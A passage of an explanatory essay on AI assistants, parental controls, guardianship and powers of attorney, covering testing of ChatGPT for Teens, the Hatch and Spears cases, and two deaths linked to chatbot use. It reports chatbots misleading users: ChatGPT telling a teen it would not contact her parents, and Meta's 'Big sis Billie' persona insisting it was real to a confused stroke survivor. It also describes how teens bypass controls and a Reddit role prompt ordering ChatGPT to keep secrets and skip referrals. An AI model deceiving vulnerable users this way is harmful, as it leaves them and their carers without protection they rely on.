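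Those ratios are a poor measure of the system, because one alert can cover many messages about the same crisis, and a parent who received 251 alerts would soon stop reading them. The speed of the alerts is more informative. The two earlier alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while both later ones came within an hour of testing on the topic. That looks like an improvement, although the figures for each period come from a single account.

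The Institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one of them is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for months, and then one night says she wants to die, may be no better protected than someone with a new account. But the accounts also differed in how long they had been linked. When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the Institute that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. Others had, and they produced no alerts either, so the Institute stands by its interpretation. It doesn't say how many new accounts were in each group.

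In the Associated Press story *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), carried by ABC News, OpenAI said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. A company representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) blamed the delay on identity checks, which are meant to stop strangers from linking to a teenager's account. The checks are a good idea, but the testers had accounts that seemed fully linked and couldn't yet produce an alert. A mother who links accounts the evening she becomes frightened for her son could face the same delay. OpenAI now mentions the delay on its help page.

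The Institute also looked at what ChatGPT told the teenager herself. Three psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service.

| ChatGPT's response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
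| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than a quarter of the referrals after the launch, but it had missed 23% before, a difference of about six prompts. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, but it varies widely by topic. They dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be responsible. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its own larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. That could be true even if ChatGPT missed the same share of crises, because the amount of hotline information also depends on how many teenagers were in distress.

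Study Hours were easy to escape. During the hours a parent has chosen, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message, but a teenager can return to the ordinary version by deleting it once per chat. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. OpenAI told Fried that the easy exit was intentional, because education experts and teenagers had advised it to make Study Hours flexible. Quiet Hours do block access, but a teenager can avoid this by changing their device's time zone.

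A teenager can also avoid the system by registering as an adult. The testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT's answers acknowledged that age, but the accounts were not moved to the teen version. OpenAI says that its age estimate can take up to two weeks, so they might have been moved later. Consumer Reports had pointed out simpler ways around the earlier controls, such as opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

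In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute discloses funding from makers of some of the products it reviews and asserts full editorial independence. The Associated Press names OpenAI as a funder of Common Sense Media. The group also advised OpenAI on the original controls, which one of the group's directors called "a good starting point". Money from OpenAI would be a reason to rate ChatGPT leniently, so it can hardly explain such a harsh rating. Money from OpenAI's competitors could encourage a harsh rating, but anyone with a few test accounts can check the main experiments by repeating them.

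### Parental responsibility and a teenager's growing capacities

Parents can do things that a chatbot can't, such as lock up the medicines or sit with their daughter through the night. The best argument for alerting them without her permission is that a caring parent who is alerted in time may save her life.

Article 5 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in line with her "evolving capacities", her growing ability to understand and decide things for herself. Article 12 gives her views weight according to her age and maturity, and Article 16 protects her privacy. The Convention binds governments, not companies, and the United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified it. The Convention is still the most widely accepted account of how parents' authority should change as a child grows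 up.

The UN committee that oversees the Convention applied these articles to life online in its General Comment No. 25 (2021). It wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to suit the child's evolving capacities, and it warns that careless monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. By that standard, OpenAI was right not to let parents read the chats, so that most of what a teenager tells ChatGPT, such as about a crush or a row with a friend, stays private.

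The design does much less to recognise teenagers' evolving capacities. A parent can impose the same settings on a 17-year-old as on a 13-year-old, and they all end at once when the teenager turns 18. The Institute compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, content or topics. OpenAI could instead reduce parents' powers in stages. For example, Quiet Hours might need the teenager's agreement from age 16, while alerts about suicide continued.

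English law has dealt with a similar conflict. Victoria Gillick wanted an assurance that doctors would not give her daughters contraceptive advice before they were 16 without her consent. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords ruled against her. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. Lord Fraser added that the doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents. ChatGPT does something similar when it encourages a teenager to talk to a trusted adult. *Gillick* offers less guidance on suicide, because a girl who understands contraception may be unable to weigh her own future during a crisis.

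In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), a study of 14-year-olds in Sweden, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that what parents knew about their children's lives came mostly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from questions or rules. This is also a practical reason for caution about monitoring, since a teenager who expects ChatGPT to report her may say less to it, and perhaps less to her parents. The Institute's test accounts can't show whether this happens, because the testers had nothing to lose by confiding.

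The Under-18 Principles allow a milder response than an alert. When a tester asked for help hiding from her mother a habit of checking her body, ChatGPT refused and urged her to tell her mother, leaving her to decide whether and how to do so. ChatGPT was less careful with a tester who had described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then said it was all a joke and asked it to tell no one. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended speaking to an adult.

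Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, in force since March 2026, requires companies to offer accessible parental supervision tools on digital services that children are likely to use. It also requires social networks to link accounts held by children up to 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks, but it gives parents no controls. The Institute says that another new California law will require companies to turn off personalised advertising and similar settings for teenagers, who shouldn't be able to turn them back on alone, even after unlinking from a parent.

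A protection that applies to every teenager has an advantage over one that parents must set up, because some parents won't do so. Torney and Radesky, two of the Institute's experts, write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Parents who have never heard of linking accounts will get no alerts about their teenager, however serious her situation.

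The Institute's remedy, keeping all teenagers off ChatGPT for now, would remove the benefits along with the risk. OpenAI says in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the Convention also protects a child's access to information. Many teenagers would presumably lie about their age or move to another chatbot, where their parents might have no controls.

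### When the parent is the danger

Amara, one of the Institute's invented teenagers, is 14. Her mother died when she was eight, and she lives with an abusive father. Writing as Amara, the testers ask ChatGPT for a plan to end her life, and in one message they say her father will kill her if ChatGPT contacts him. The Institute counts the missing alert on Amara's accounts as a failure, as it does for the other three characters. But an alert about a real girl in her position would probably have gone to her abusive father.

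She can't easily protect herself by unlinking, because OpenAI would notify him. She may also have had little choice about linking if he pays for her phone and insisted on it. In a home with coercive control, one person can use both the invitation to link and the unlinking notice to watch another.

The reviewers who check flagged conversations are in the best position to notice when a linked parent is a source of the danger. OpenAI's help page describes the concerns they look for but doesn't include a step for checking this. The company plans to involve the emergency services if it can't reach a parent, but that plan doesn't address cases where it shouldn't contact the parent. A reviewer who reads that a girl is afraid of her father could hold back the alert and make sure she sees a hotline number, or contact the emergency services if her life is in immediate danger. Doing nothing would be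 a poor response because Amara is still suicidal.

OpenAI could also let a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive alerts instead of the parent. Adults who use Trusted Contact, a separate alert feature, already choose who receives theirs. A parent may object that a 15-year-old would pick the most lenient adult. OpenAI could reduce that risk by alerting both adults by default and leaving out the parent only when a reviewer finds signs of abuse.

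The Institute asks OpenAI either to offer a "notification or resource pathway" to teenagers whose parents haven't linked accounts or to make linking compulsory. More resources would help Amara, but compulsory linking would require her to connect with her father before she could use ChatGPT. The Institute also wants alerts to include the time and further details of the conversation. Those details would help a loving mother decide what to do that evening, but they would also give a violent father more to punish his child for.

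Teenagers at least need to know that alerts exist. On a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. This is narrowly accurate, since other software and human reviewers send the alerts. But a girl who reads it will believe that her parents can't find out, and may disclose more as a result. OpenAI promises transparency in its principles, so ChatGPT should tell teenagers that it can't promise secrecy and that a linked parent may receive an alert if the teenager's life seems to be at risk.

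### Whether a parent's settings can count as the teenager's endorsement

A parent who turns on Quiet Hours at ten o'clock has made a decision for the teenager. The setting is on the teenager's account, but that doesn't mean she endorses it. It may still be a good rule. Parents of a 13-year-old don't need her approval for every limit they set, because their responsibility for her justifies the limit. An assistant should describe such a rule as her parent's choice and shouldn't tell her that it is helping her keep to her own goals.

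Sometimes the teenager chooses the limit herself, since she can schedule Study Hours and invite a parent to link accounts. A 16-year-old who sets Study Hours before her exams is in much the same position as the 78-year-old man who asked his assistant to keep him going to his swimming class. If she deletes the "@study" prefix, ChatGPT could ask whether she means to make an exception, as OpenAI's rules suggest for the user who had resolved to stop ordering sweets on impulse.

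If her father set the schedule, deleting the same prefix breaks his rule, whatever she thinks of her own study habits, and he may believe the rule still holds. This is part of the dispute between OpenAI and the Institute. OpenAI presents Study Hours as a flexible way to build a habit, which suits a teenager who wants the habit. The Institute judges them as a parental control and proposes a lock that teenagers can't bypass by deleting the prefix or changing the time zone. A lock seems reasonable for a 13-year-old whose parents want one, but a default that a 17-year-old can turn off is probably better practice for the following year, when nobody will be setting her hours. Either way, her father should know whether he has turned on a lock or a default.

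A teenager's acceptance of the invitation to link accounts is weak evidence that she endorses everything that follows. She may have accepted because it was a condition of having a phone, and she may not have understood what triggers an alert. Her parent can also change the settings later without asking her. Staying linked adds little evidence, because her parent is notified if she leaves. To learn her view, someone has to ask her, ideally before a crisis, whether she would want a parent to know if she were in danger, and which parent. Plenty of teenagers might say yes. If she says no because her father hits her, any reviewer should take that reason seriously, but an objection that her mother would make a fuss may not outweigh a risk to her life.

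Her answer may also change with time. On Christman's account, her autonomy depends on whether she would feel alienated from the arrangement if she looked back on how it came about. At 20, she may be grateful for an alert that made her furious at 15. Her gratitude wouldn't show that she had agreed at the time, but it would be a reason to think her parents had used their authority well.

OpenAI gives a week's notice before a user turns 18. The teen protections currently switch off by default at that point, and a user who wants the sensitive-content setting has to find it and turn it back on. OpenAI could instead use that week to show her each limit her parents set and let her choose which to keep.

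## Legal authority over another adult: the Hatch and Spears cases

Parents lose most of their legal authority over a child when the child turns eighteen. After that, a relative who wants to decide for an adult generally needs a legally recognised power. When someone types "I'm her guardian" or "I have power of attorney", an assistant can't judge the claim by how much the writer seems to care. Much also depends on whether the adult can make the decision herself.

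### Capacity for one decision at one time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people aged 16 and over who can't make their own. It relies on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and they must try all practicable ways of helping her decide before treating her as unable to decide. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

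Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice by any means. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that a person can lack capacity for one matter but not another, and that capacity can come and go.

Suppose the 78-year-old with the Thursday swimming class develops dementia. Even if he can't decide whether to sell his house, he may still be able to decide about the class, because he only needs to understand how tired he'll be and what he'd miss. His decision still counts if he has forgotten the conversation by dinner, because he only has to retain the information long enough to decide. If an infection leaves him confused on Wednesday, he may have recovered by Friday, so a decision that can wait until then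 should wait. A note in an assistant's memory that "Dad has dementia" therefore doesn't show what he can decide today.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who makes a decision for an adult who lacks the capacity to make it must act in that person's best interests. They must involve the person as far as possible, consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and consult the person's carers where practicable. The Act's Explanatory Notes distinguish this from substituted judgement, which means deciding as the person would have decided. Under the best-interests test, the person's wishes are one of several factors, none of which has automatic priority. In *Aintree v James* (2013), however, the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, which brings the two approaches closer together.

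Caregivers in England and Wales can do a lot without being formally appointed. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a daughter who helps her father wash or has disability aids delivered, provided she takes reasonable steps to check that he can't decide for himself and reasonably believes she is acting in his best interests. She can pay for the aids with cash he keeps at home. But she can't get into his bank account without a registered power of attorney or a court order, because the bank's contract is with him. His account with an AI assistant is more like the bank account than the cash, since a company holds it under a contract with him.

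### Guardians, attorneys and supporters

In the United States, a guardian's authority comes from a state court. Hamilton (2023), in *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, defines guardianship as authority to make personal or property decisions for someone whose capacity is reduced, for example by dementia or a brain injury. A plenary guardian makes all the decisions, while a limited guardian makes only those the court specifies. California calls guardianship of an adult a conservatorship.

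A power of attorney is a document that a person signs, while she still has capacity, to choose who will act for her. The person she chooses is called her attorney but need not be a lawyer. The term in American statutes is "agent," which can now be confused with AI agents.

In supported decision-making, a person with a disability keeps the right to decide and chooses people to help. A law in Washington, D.C., describes this support as helping an adult understand the options and consequences without "making decisions for the adult".

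| | Who sets it up | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | A court, sometimes against the person's will | The guardian, within the court's order | The court ends it or the order expires |
| Power of attorney | The person, while she has capacity | The attorney, within the terms of the document | The person revokes it while she has capacity, or a court ends it |
| Supported decision-making | The person, who chooses her supporters | The person | The person stops using it |

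These differences can blur when a supporter explains only the option she prefers, because she has then more or less made the decision, and no court reviews her conduct. In *Supported Decision-Making* (2013), Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found little evidence of how the method works in practice and warned that it could allow supporters to manipulate some of the people they help.

*State Guardianship Laws and Supported Decision-Making in the United States* (Martinis et al., 2021) cites an estimate of 1.5 million adults under guardianship in the United States, three times the figure for 1995. It found that 31 of 51 jurisdictions required courts to impose the least restrictive form of guardianship, but also cites a study in which more than 90% of the guardianships sampled were plenary, or full.

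### Article 12 and people who cannot decide

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make binding decisions, such as signing a lease. Britain has ratified the Convention, but the United States has only signed it.

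In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the Convention, gave Article 12 a radical reading and called on governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Under the committee's corrected definition, a system is substitute decision-making if it removes a person's legal capacity (even for a single decision), lets someone else appoint the decision-maker against her will, or bases decisions on her supposed best interests instead of her own will and preferences. The English best-interests test meets the third criterion, and a guardianship limited to medical decisions meets the first, so both count as substitute decision-making.

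The committee says that an impairment must never be grounds for denying legal capacity. It objects that capacity tests discriminate against disabled people and assume that assessors can measure the inner workings of the mind. Other adults can marry unwisely or make risky loans to relatives without first passing a test.

Some people can't decide even with support. A man in a coma has no current view about surgery, and a woman with advanced dementia may not understand any explanation of it. For such cases, the committee says that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. But someone still has to choose that interpretation, which may be difficult if she has said different things over the years. Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather, in *Adverse consequences of article 12* (2018), argue that abandoning capacity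 tests would harm people with mental disabilities in six ways, and propose combining the tests with support.

Colombia has gone further than most countries by abolishing guardianship for disabled adults in 2019, though a judge can still appoint a supporter for someone who has no means of expressing her wishes. The committee is still pressing for change elsewhere, and objected to the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland, according to findings collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

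The reply shows that someone must sometimes decide for another person, but it doesn't justify guardianship for a woman who can say where she wants to live and explain why.

### Ross v. Hatch

Margaret Hatch, known as Jenny, has Down syndrome and, according to the Portland Press Herald, an IQ of about 50. By 2012 she had worked for five years in a paid job at a Virginia thrift store and had kept her own apartment. She went to church and volunteered on political campaigns. Martinis and colleagues cite this history as evidence that she was already making her own decisions with help. Jonathan Martinis was her lawyer, so their article gives her side of the case.

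In March 2012 Hatch hurt her back in a bicycle accident and moved in with Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, friends who owned the store. About ten weeks later they let a caseworker move her to a group home, because they believed it was the only way she could qualify for publicly funded services. Once she had qualified, she returned to them on 6 August. Two days later, her mother and stepfather, Julia and Richard Ross, petitioned for guardianship.

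The Rosses wanted the right to decide where Hatch lived, what medical treatment she received and whom she saw. They considered a group home the safest place for her. Hatch's grandmother told the Press Herald that Julia Ross had arranged her life so she was always within 20 minutes of her daughter, and that Hatch's confidence came from how her parents had raised her. The petition could therefore have come from real devotion, but the Rosses were requesting the same powers whatever their motive.

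The court put Hatch under a temporary guardianship, and she spent most of the following year in group homes. Staff took her phone and laptop and kept her from seeing her friends, according to the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making's *Jenny Hatch Justice Project Trial Information*. She lost her job at the store and ran away from several of the homes. "They treated me like a child, but I'm an adult," she later said in Disability Scoop's *Center To Promote Alternatives To Guardianship*. In February 2013 a judge transferred the temporary guardianship from a nonprofit organisation to the Rosses. Hatch cried "No!" in the courtroom, according to Disability Scoop's *Woman With Disability Battles Mother Over Independent Living* (2013).

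At trial, Hatch's lawyers argued that Virginia law allowed guardianship only as a last resort, and that she didn't need a guardian because friends already helped her understand and make decisions. Peter Blanck, an expert on disability law, called the powers the Rosses wanted "a kind of civil death".

Judge David Pugh ruled on 2 August 2013, after six days of trial. He believed Hatch needed a guardian, but he took her preferences into account and appointed Morris and Talbert for one year, with authority over only medical and safety decisions. Hatch kept all her other rights, and her guardians had to help her move to supported decision-making by the end of the year. She went home with them on the day of the ruling.

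The ruling in Hatch's case was a little narrower than advocates suggest when they describe her as the first person in the United States to win the right to choose how she lived by using supported decision-making. Pugh didn't find that she could manage without a guardian, and his order quoted an expert who said that guardians should use substituted judgement. Under that approach, a guardian works out what Hatch would choose and decides for her, whereas a supporter explains the options and lets her decide. Other courts also didn't have to follow the order, because it came from a trial court. But the order expired on schedule in 2014, and Martinis and colleagues report that she has since lived and worked where she wants.

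### The Spears conservatorship

Britney Spears, the pop singer, was 26 when a California judge placed her in a conservatorship in February 2008. According to The New York Times' *Britney Spears Conservatorship Testimony, Annotated* (2021), the judge acted amid concerns about her mental health and possible substance abuse, and gave her once-estranged father, Jamie Spears, oversight of her life and money. The concerns had some basis, since doctors had twice held her in hospital for psychiatric evaluation that January. A conservatorship of the person covered matters such as her health and daily life, and a conservatorship of the estate covered her money. In 2019 Jamie Spears stepped back from the conservatorship of the person, citing his health, and Jodi Montgomery, a professional conservator, took over temporarily.

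The conservatorship lasted more than 13 years, during which Spears released four albums and performed for four years in Las Vegas. She rarely discussed it in public until she addressed the court by phone on 23 June 2021. *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears' court hearing statement* (Mossburg) records her saying that she had stayed away from court because she felt nobody had listened to her last time. She told the judge the people in charge of her had made her work and take lithium against her will, and wouldn't let her have a contraceptive device removed. She also said she hadn't known she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. TODAY reported that she now wanted it to end "without having to be evaluated".

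After a recess, her father's lawyer read a brief statement saying that her father loved and missed her and was sorry to see her in so much pain (PinkNews' *10 troubling details from Britney Spears' bombshell court appearance*, 2021). In a later filing, his lawyers asked the court to investigate her allegations and pointed out that he hadn't controlled her personal affairs for nearly two years. Earlier in 2021, one of the lawyers, Vivian Thoreen, had portrayed him on television as a loyal father who had rescued his daughter from a life-threatening situation.

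The New York Times released the documentary *Controlling Britney Spears* that September. In it, Alex Vlasov, a former employee of the conservatorship's security firm, said the firm had used Britney's iCloud account to copy the contents of her phone to another device, including messages to and from her lawyer. He also said it had secretly recorded sound in her bedroom. Jamie Spears's lawyer replied that all of Jamie's actions were within the authority the court had given him, and that Britney, her court-appointed lawyer or the court had known of them and consented. The firm's lawyer said the firm had acted legally and ethically.

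By then Jamie Spears had himself asked the court to end the conservatorship. Judge Brenda Penny suspended him as conservator of the estate on 29 September and ended the entire conservatorship on 12 November without requiring a new psychiatric evaluation.

### How the two arrangements differed

For about a year Hatch had even less freedom than Spears, who could at least stay in her own house under her father's powers. Pugh's final order then limited Hatch's guardians to medical and safety decisions, while the final order for Spears let her conservators control her medical care, her money and much of her working life until 2021. Capacity depends on the decision, so headlining a Las Vegas show didn't prove that Spears could manage a fortune or weigh up a psychiatric drug, though some of her supporters thought it plainly showed she had capacity. The same principle counts against the conservatorship,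 since trouble managing money wouldn't justify control over contraception.

Hatch's guardianship had an end date, so anyone who wanted it to continue would have had to return to court and argue for it. Spears's conservatorship continued until a judge ended it. Her case was reviewed, but an end date would probably have served her better. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* explains that American courts use investigators to interview the adult and check whether the guardian is suitable. In 2016, according to confidential records that journalists obtained in 2021, Spears told an investigator that the conservatorship had become oppressive and controlling. The investigator recommended a path to independence but concluded that the conservatorship was still in her best interests, and it lasted another five years.

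Jamie Spears drew a salary of $16,000 a month from his daughter's estate and took a share of the revenue from some of her shows. Even if he managed her affairs honestly, these payments gave him a reason to keep her working and to keep the conservatorship going. Hatch's case is less clear-cut than her supporters suggested. The Press Herald doesn't describe any financial motive for the Rosses, whereas Morris and Talbert employed her, housed her and then became her guardians. An employer with power over a worker's medical decisions has a conflict of interest. It was less worrying here because their powers were limited, their term was one year and Hatch had chosen them.

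Both women had trouble getting independent help. Hatch's lawyers at first couldn't see her unless they promised not to discuss the case with her. A judge decided in 2008 that Spears lacked the capacity to hire her own lawyer, and her court-appointed lawyer stayed until July 2021, when Judge Penny let her choose a replacement. If Vlasov's account is right, Spears's messages to her lawyer weren't private. Guardians may have good reasons to limit someone's phone use, for example if she keeps sending money to strangers, but those limits also make it harder for her to report a bad guardian.

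An assistant could have quickly told Spears that a conservatee can petition to end a conservatorship. It should tell people in her position how to contact the court, a lawyer or a disability rights organisation, even if a guardian has told it not to discuss the subject. This does little harm to a guardian who acts properly, because the court still decides whether to end the arrangement. As with teenagers' linked accounts, the assistant shouldn't promise secrecy, and it should tell users that it can't before they type anything they'd want to keep from their guardian.

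### What an assistant would have to know before obeying an attorney

Suppose the daughter with her father's tablet writes, "I have power of attorney, so cancel his swimming." English law has two kinds of lasting power of attorney, one for property and money and the other for health and welfare. She can use the first while her father still has capacity, if he gives permission. The second covers his daily routine, but she can use it only when he lacks capacity to make that particular decision. If he can decide about swimming, neither power lets her overrule him, and the assistant should ask him.

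Even when he can't decide, the document may contain instructions that rule out what she wants. Some acts also need more than a power of attorney. If she has an assistant keep him indoors at night with a smart lock, that counts as restraint under the Mental Capacity Act, whether or not he resists. The lock has to be necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to the risk. Confinement severe enough to deprive him of his liberty requires further legal safeguards. The test for those is in flux, and an assistant can't be expected to settle in a chat whether a lock meets it. The UK Supreme Court clarified the definition of deprivation of liberty on 2 June 2026, in a judgment noted in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty* (2026). The ruling effectively dismissed the "acid test" that practitioners had relied on, according to the International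 Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026).

It also matters whether the daughter is really the attorney. The Office of the Public Guardian (2020) registers these powers in England and Wales. Any organisation that needs to check one can view an official summary online, using the father's name and an access code from him or his attorney. An AI company could use this service to confirm that the power exists, but a sister or a paid carer might have found the code, so the company would have to check the user's identity separately. The Office adds that organisations must make sure the attorney is acting within the father's choices. The United States has no national register, so American companies depend more on copies of the document and sworn statements.

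A genuine document can also be out of date. The father may have revoked the power while he had capacity, or a court may have cancelled it. Jamie Spears's court order over his daughter's estate was valid on 28 September 2021 but no longer gave him authority by the next evening. An AI company that gives a proxy access should recheck the proxy's authority regularly and act quickly when somebody reports a change.

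Even if everything is in order, the father's present wishes still matter. English law requires his attorney to consider them. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which more than half of American states have adopted, an attorney must follow the person's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them. So if he says on Thursday morning that he'd like to go swimming, the assistant should tell his daughter before cancelling his class. She may have a good reason to cancel, such as a doctor's warning about his heart, and if he lacks the capacity to weigh that reason, she can decide. The assistant should also tell him what has happened to his class, in words he can follow.

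The assistant can do little of this checking inside the conversation. A photograph of a power of attorney is easy to fake, so a model that accepts one lets anyone who can edit an image take control of the account. The company should verify the documents and then give the daughter a separate login, limited to the matters her power covers. Her messages would then be labeled with her name, so a later instruction from her wouldn't replace one from her father unnoticed. Until then, the assistant can still help her with tasks that need no authority over him, such as finding a gentler class or drafting a letter to the pool.

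### Access to the account itself

An attorney may also want to read what the father has told the assistant. Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law on access by fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else. The Utah Code's *Disclosure of content of electronic communications of principal* (2024), a typical version, requires a company to disclose the content of someone's electronic communications to an attorney only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over that content. The attorney must send a written request and a copy of the power of attorney, and certify that it is in effect. Georgia Code's *Custodian's Disclosure Under Power of Attorney* also requires this certification.

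The model law requires less for other digital assets, such as stored files, for which general authority to act can be enough. It predates chatbots, and it's unclear whether a conversation with one counts as an electronic communication or a stored file. A standard power of attorney that never mentions messages won't give access to the father's chat history if it's a communication, but might if it's only a stored file. The stricter reading seems better, since people tell assistants things they'd hesitate to put in an email, some of which may be about the person holding the power of attorney.

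Guardians have to go back to court to get access to digital assets. Under the model law, reproduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2019), a judge can grant access after an opportunity for a hearing, but the guardian cannot see the content of communications unless the judge orders otherwise. Copying a phone through its backup account, as Vlasov described, avoids that procedure because the company never receives a request it could refuse.

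The law also forbids fiduciaries to use their access to impersonate the account holder, which is another argument for separate logins. People can decide in advance who may see their account if the company offers an online tool for this. If the tool lets them change their choice at any time, that choice overrides a contrary instruction in a power of attorney. With such a tool, the father could let his daughter see his calendar but not his conversations.

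AI assistant companies' terms make little provision for legal proxies. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 barred users from sharing their credentials or making an account available to anyone else, but also required anyone using the service on another person's behalf to have authority to accept the terms for them. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban on sharing. Neither document explains how a guardian or someone with power of attorney should prove their authority or what they could then do. A daughter with a valid power of attorney may find it easier to type in her father's password, which puts her in the same position as a relative with no authority.

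### AI in supported decision-making

An assistant may be more useful for helping someone decide than for taking orders from her proxy. English law requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before they treat her as unable to, including explaining the decision in simple language or with visual aids. An assistant can rewrite a tenancy agreement at the reading level a tenant needs, then explain it again the next day. As such tools spread, guardians will find it harder to argue that nothing could have helped.

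Research on this use is at an early stage. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) introduces a prototype that people train on their preferences for future medical care, to study whether such a system should support decisions, act as a proxy or take a role in between. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) identifies five mechanisms in AI systems for older adults with cognitive impairment, only one of which directly supports the user's own understanding and judgement. The other four reduce risk, for instance by limiting what the system can say or bringing in a human decision-maker.

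*What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026) explores what parents think of technology that could help adults with intellectual disabilities live independently. Many guardianship petitions stem from the worry in its title, and a parent who trusts the technology may feel less need for a court order. But parents' views can't show what their adult children want from it, and the Rosses and their daughter would probably have wanted different things from an assistant.

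An AI system probably can't be a supporter in the legal sense, since Maine's law, for example, describes assistance from persons whom the individual chooses. She and her supporters can still use one together, as long as she controls it. If her brother instructs the assistant to recommend the group home, she'll get his opinion in what sounds like neutral advice. She should be able to see any such instruction and ask the assistant to set out the case for living with her friends.

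The assistant's fluency could also mislead a court. A woman who dictates a few words about where she wants to live can now send the judge two well-argued pages. The letter may express her wishes accurately, but it doesn't show that she understood its arguments, and an opponent could use that to dismiss her real views. She would do better to keep her own words in the letter and use the assistant to practise explaining her reasons aloud, since a judge or an assessor will want to hear them from her.

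## Relatives alerted about an adult user: ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

Most adults have no guardian or person with power of attorney, so their relatives have no legal right to see what they type to an assistant. In August 2025, two American families said publicly that they had each found a relative's chatbot conversations too late to act on them.

### What the two families knew

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never fully regained his concentration after a stroke in 2017. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, that he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag to visit a friend in New York City. Linda knew he no longer had friends there and suspected a scam. She put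 their daughter Julie on the phone to talk him out of going, distracted him with an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off for the train that evening while his family followed the device's location online. He fell on the way and died three days later.

The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. It had flirted with him, invited him to an apartment and given him an address. He had told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused, and when he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it said yes. To change his mind, his family needed to know that nobody was waiting for him. The evidence was on the phone Linda had hidden, where they found the messages the next day. Meta declined to comment on his death.

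An alert might have helped Linda, but he hadn't agreed to one, and nobody had yet assessed whether he could make such decisions. A truthful answer to his question would have needed no one's permission, and Julie told Horwitz that it would probably have deterred him from believing a woman was waiting in New York.

In the autumn of 2024, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had left her job as a health policy analyst, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and around Thanksgiving she first used the word "depression". Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. But her parents, her best friend and the therapist didn't know that she was thinking about suicide. She died in early February 2025. Months later, the friend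 asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit that made ChatGPT act as a therapist named Harry. The Buffalo television station WKBW reports that the prompt told ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT still advised her to seek professional help, list emergency contacts and call 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, acknowledged in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), that Harry had said many of the right things, but argued that it had catered to her daughter's "impulse to hide the worst".

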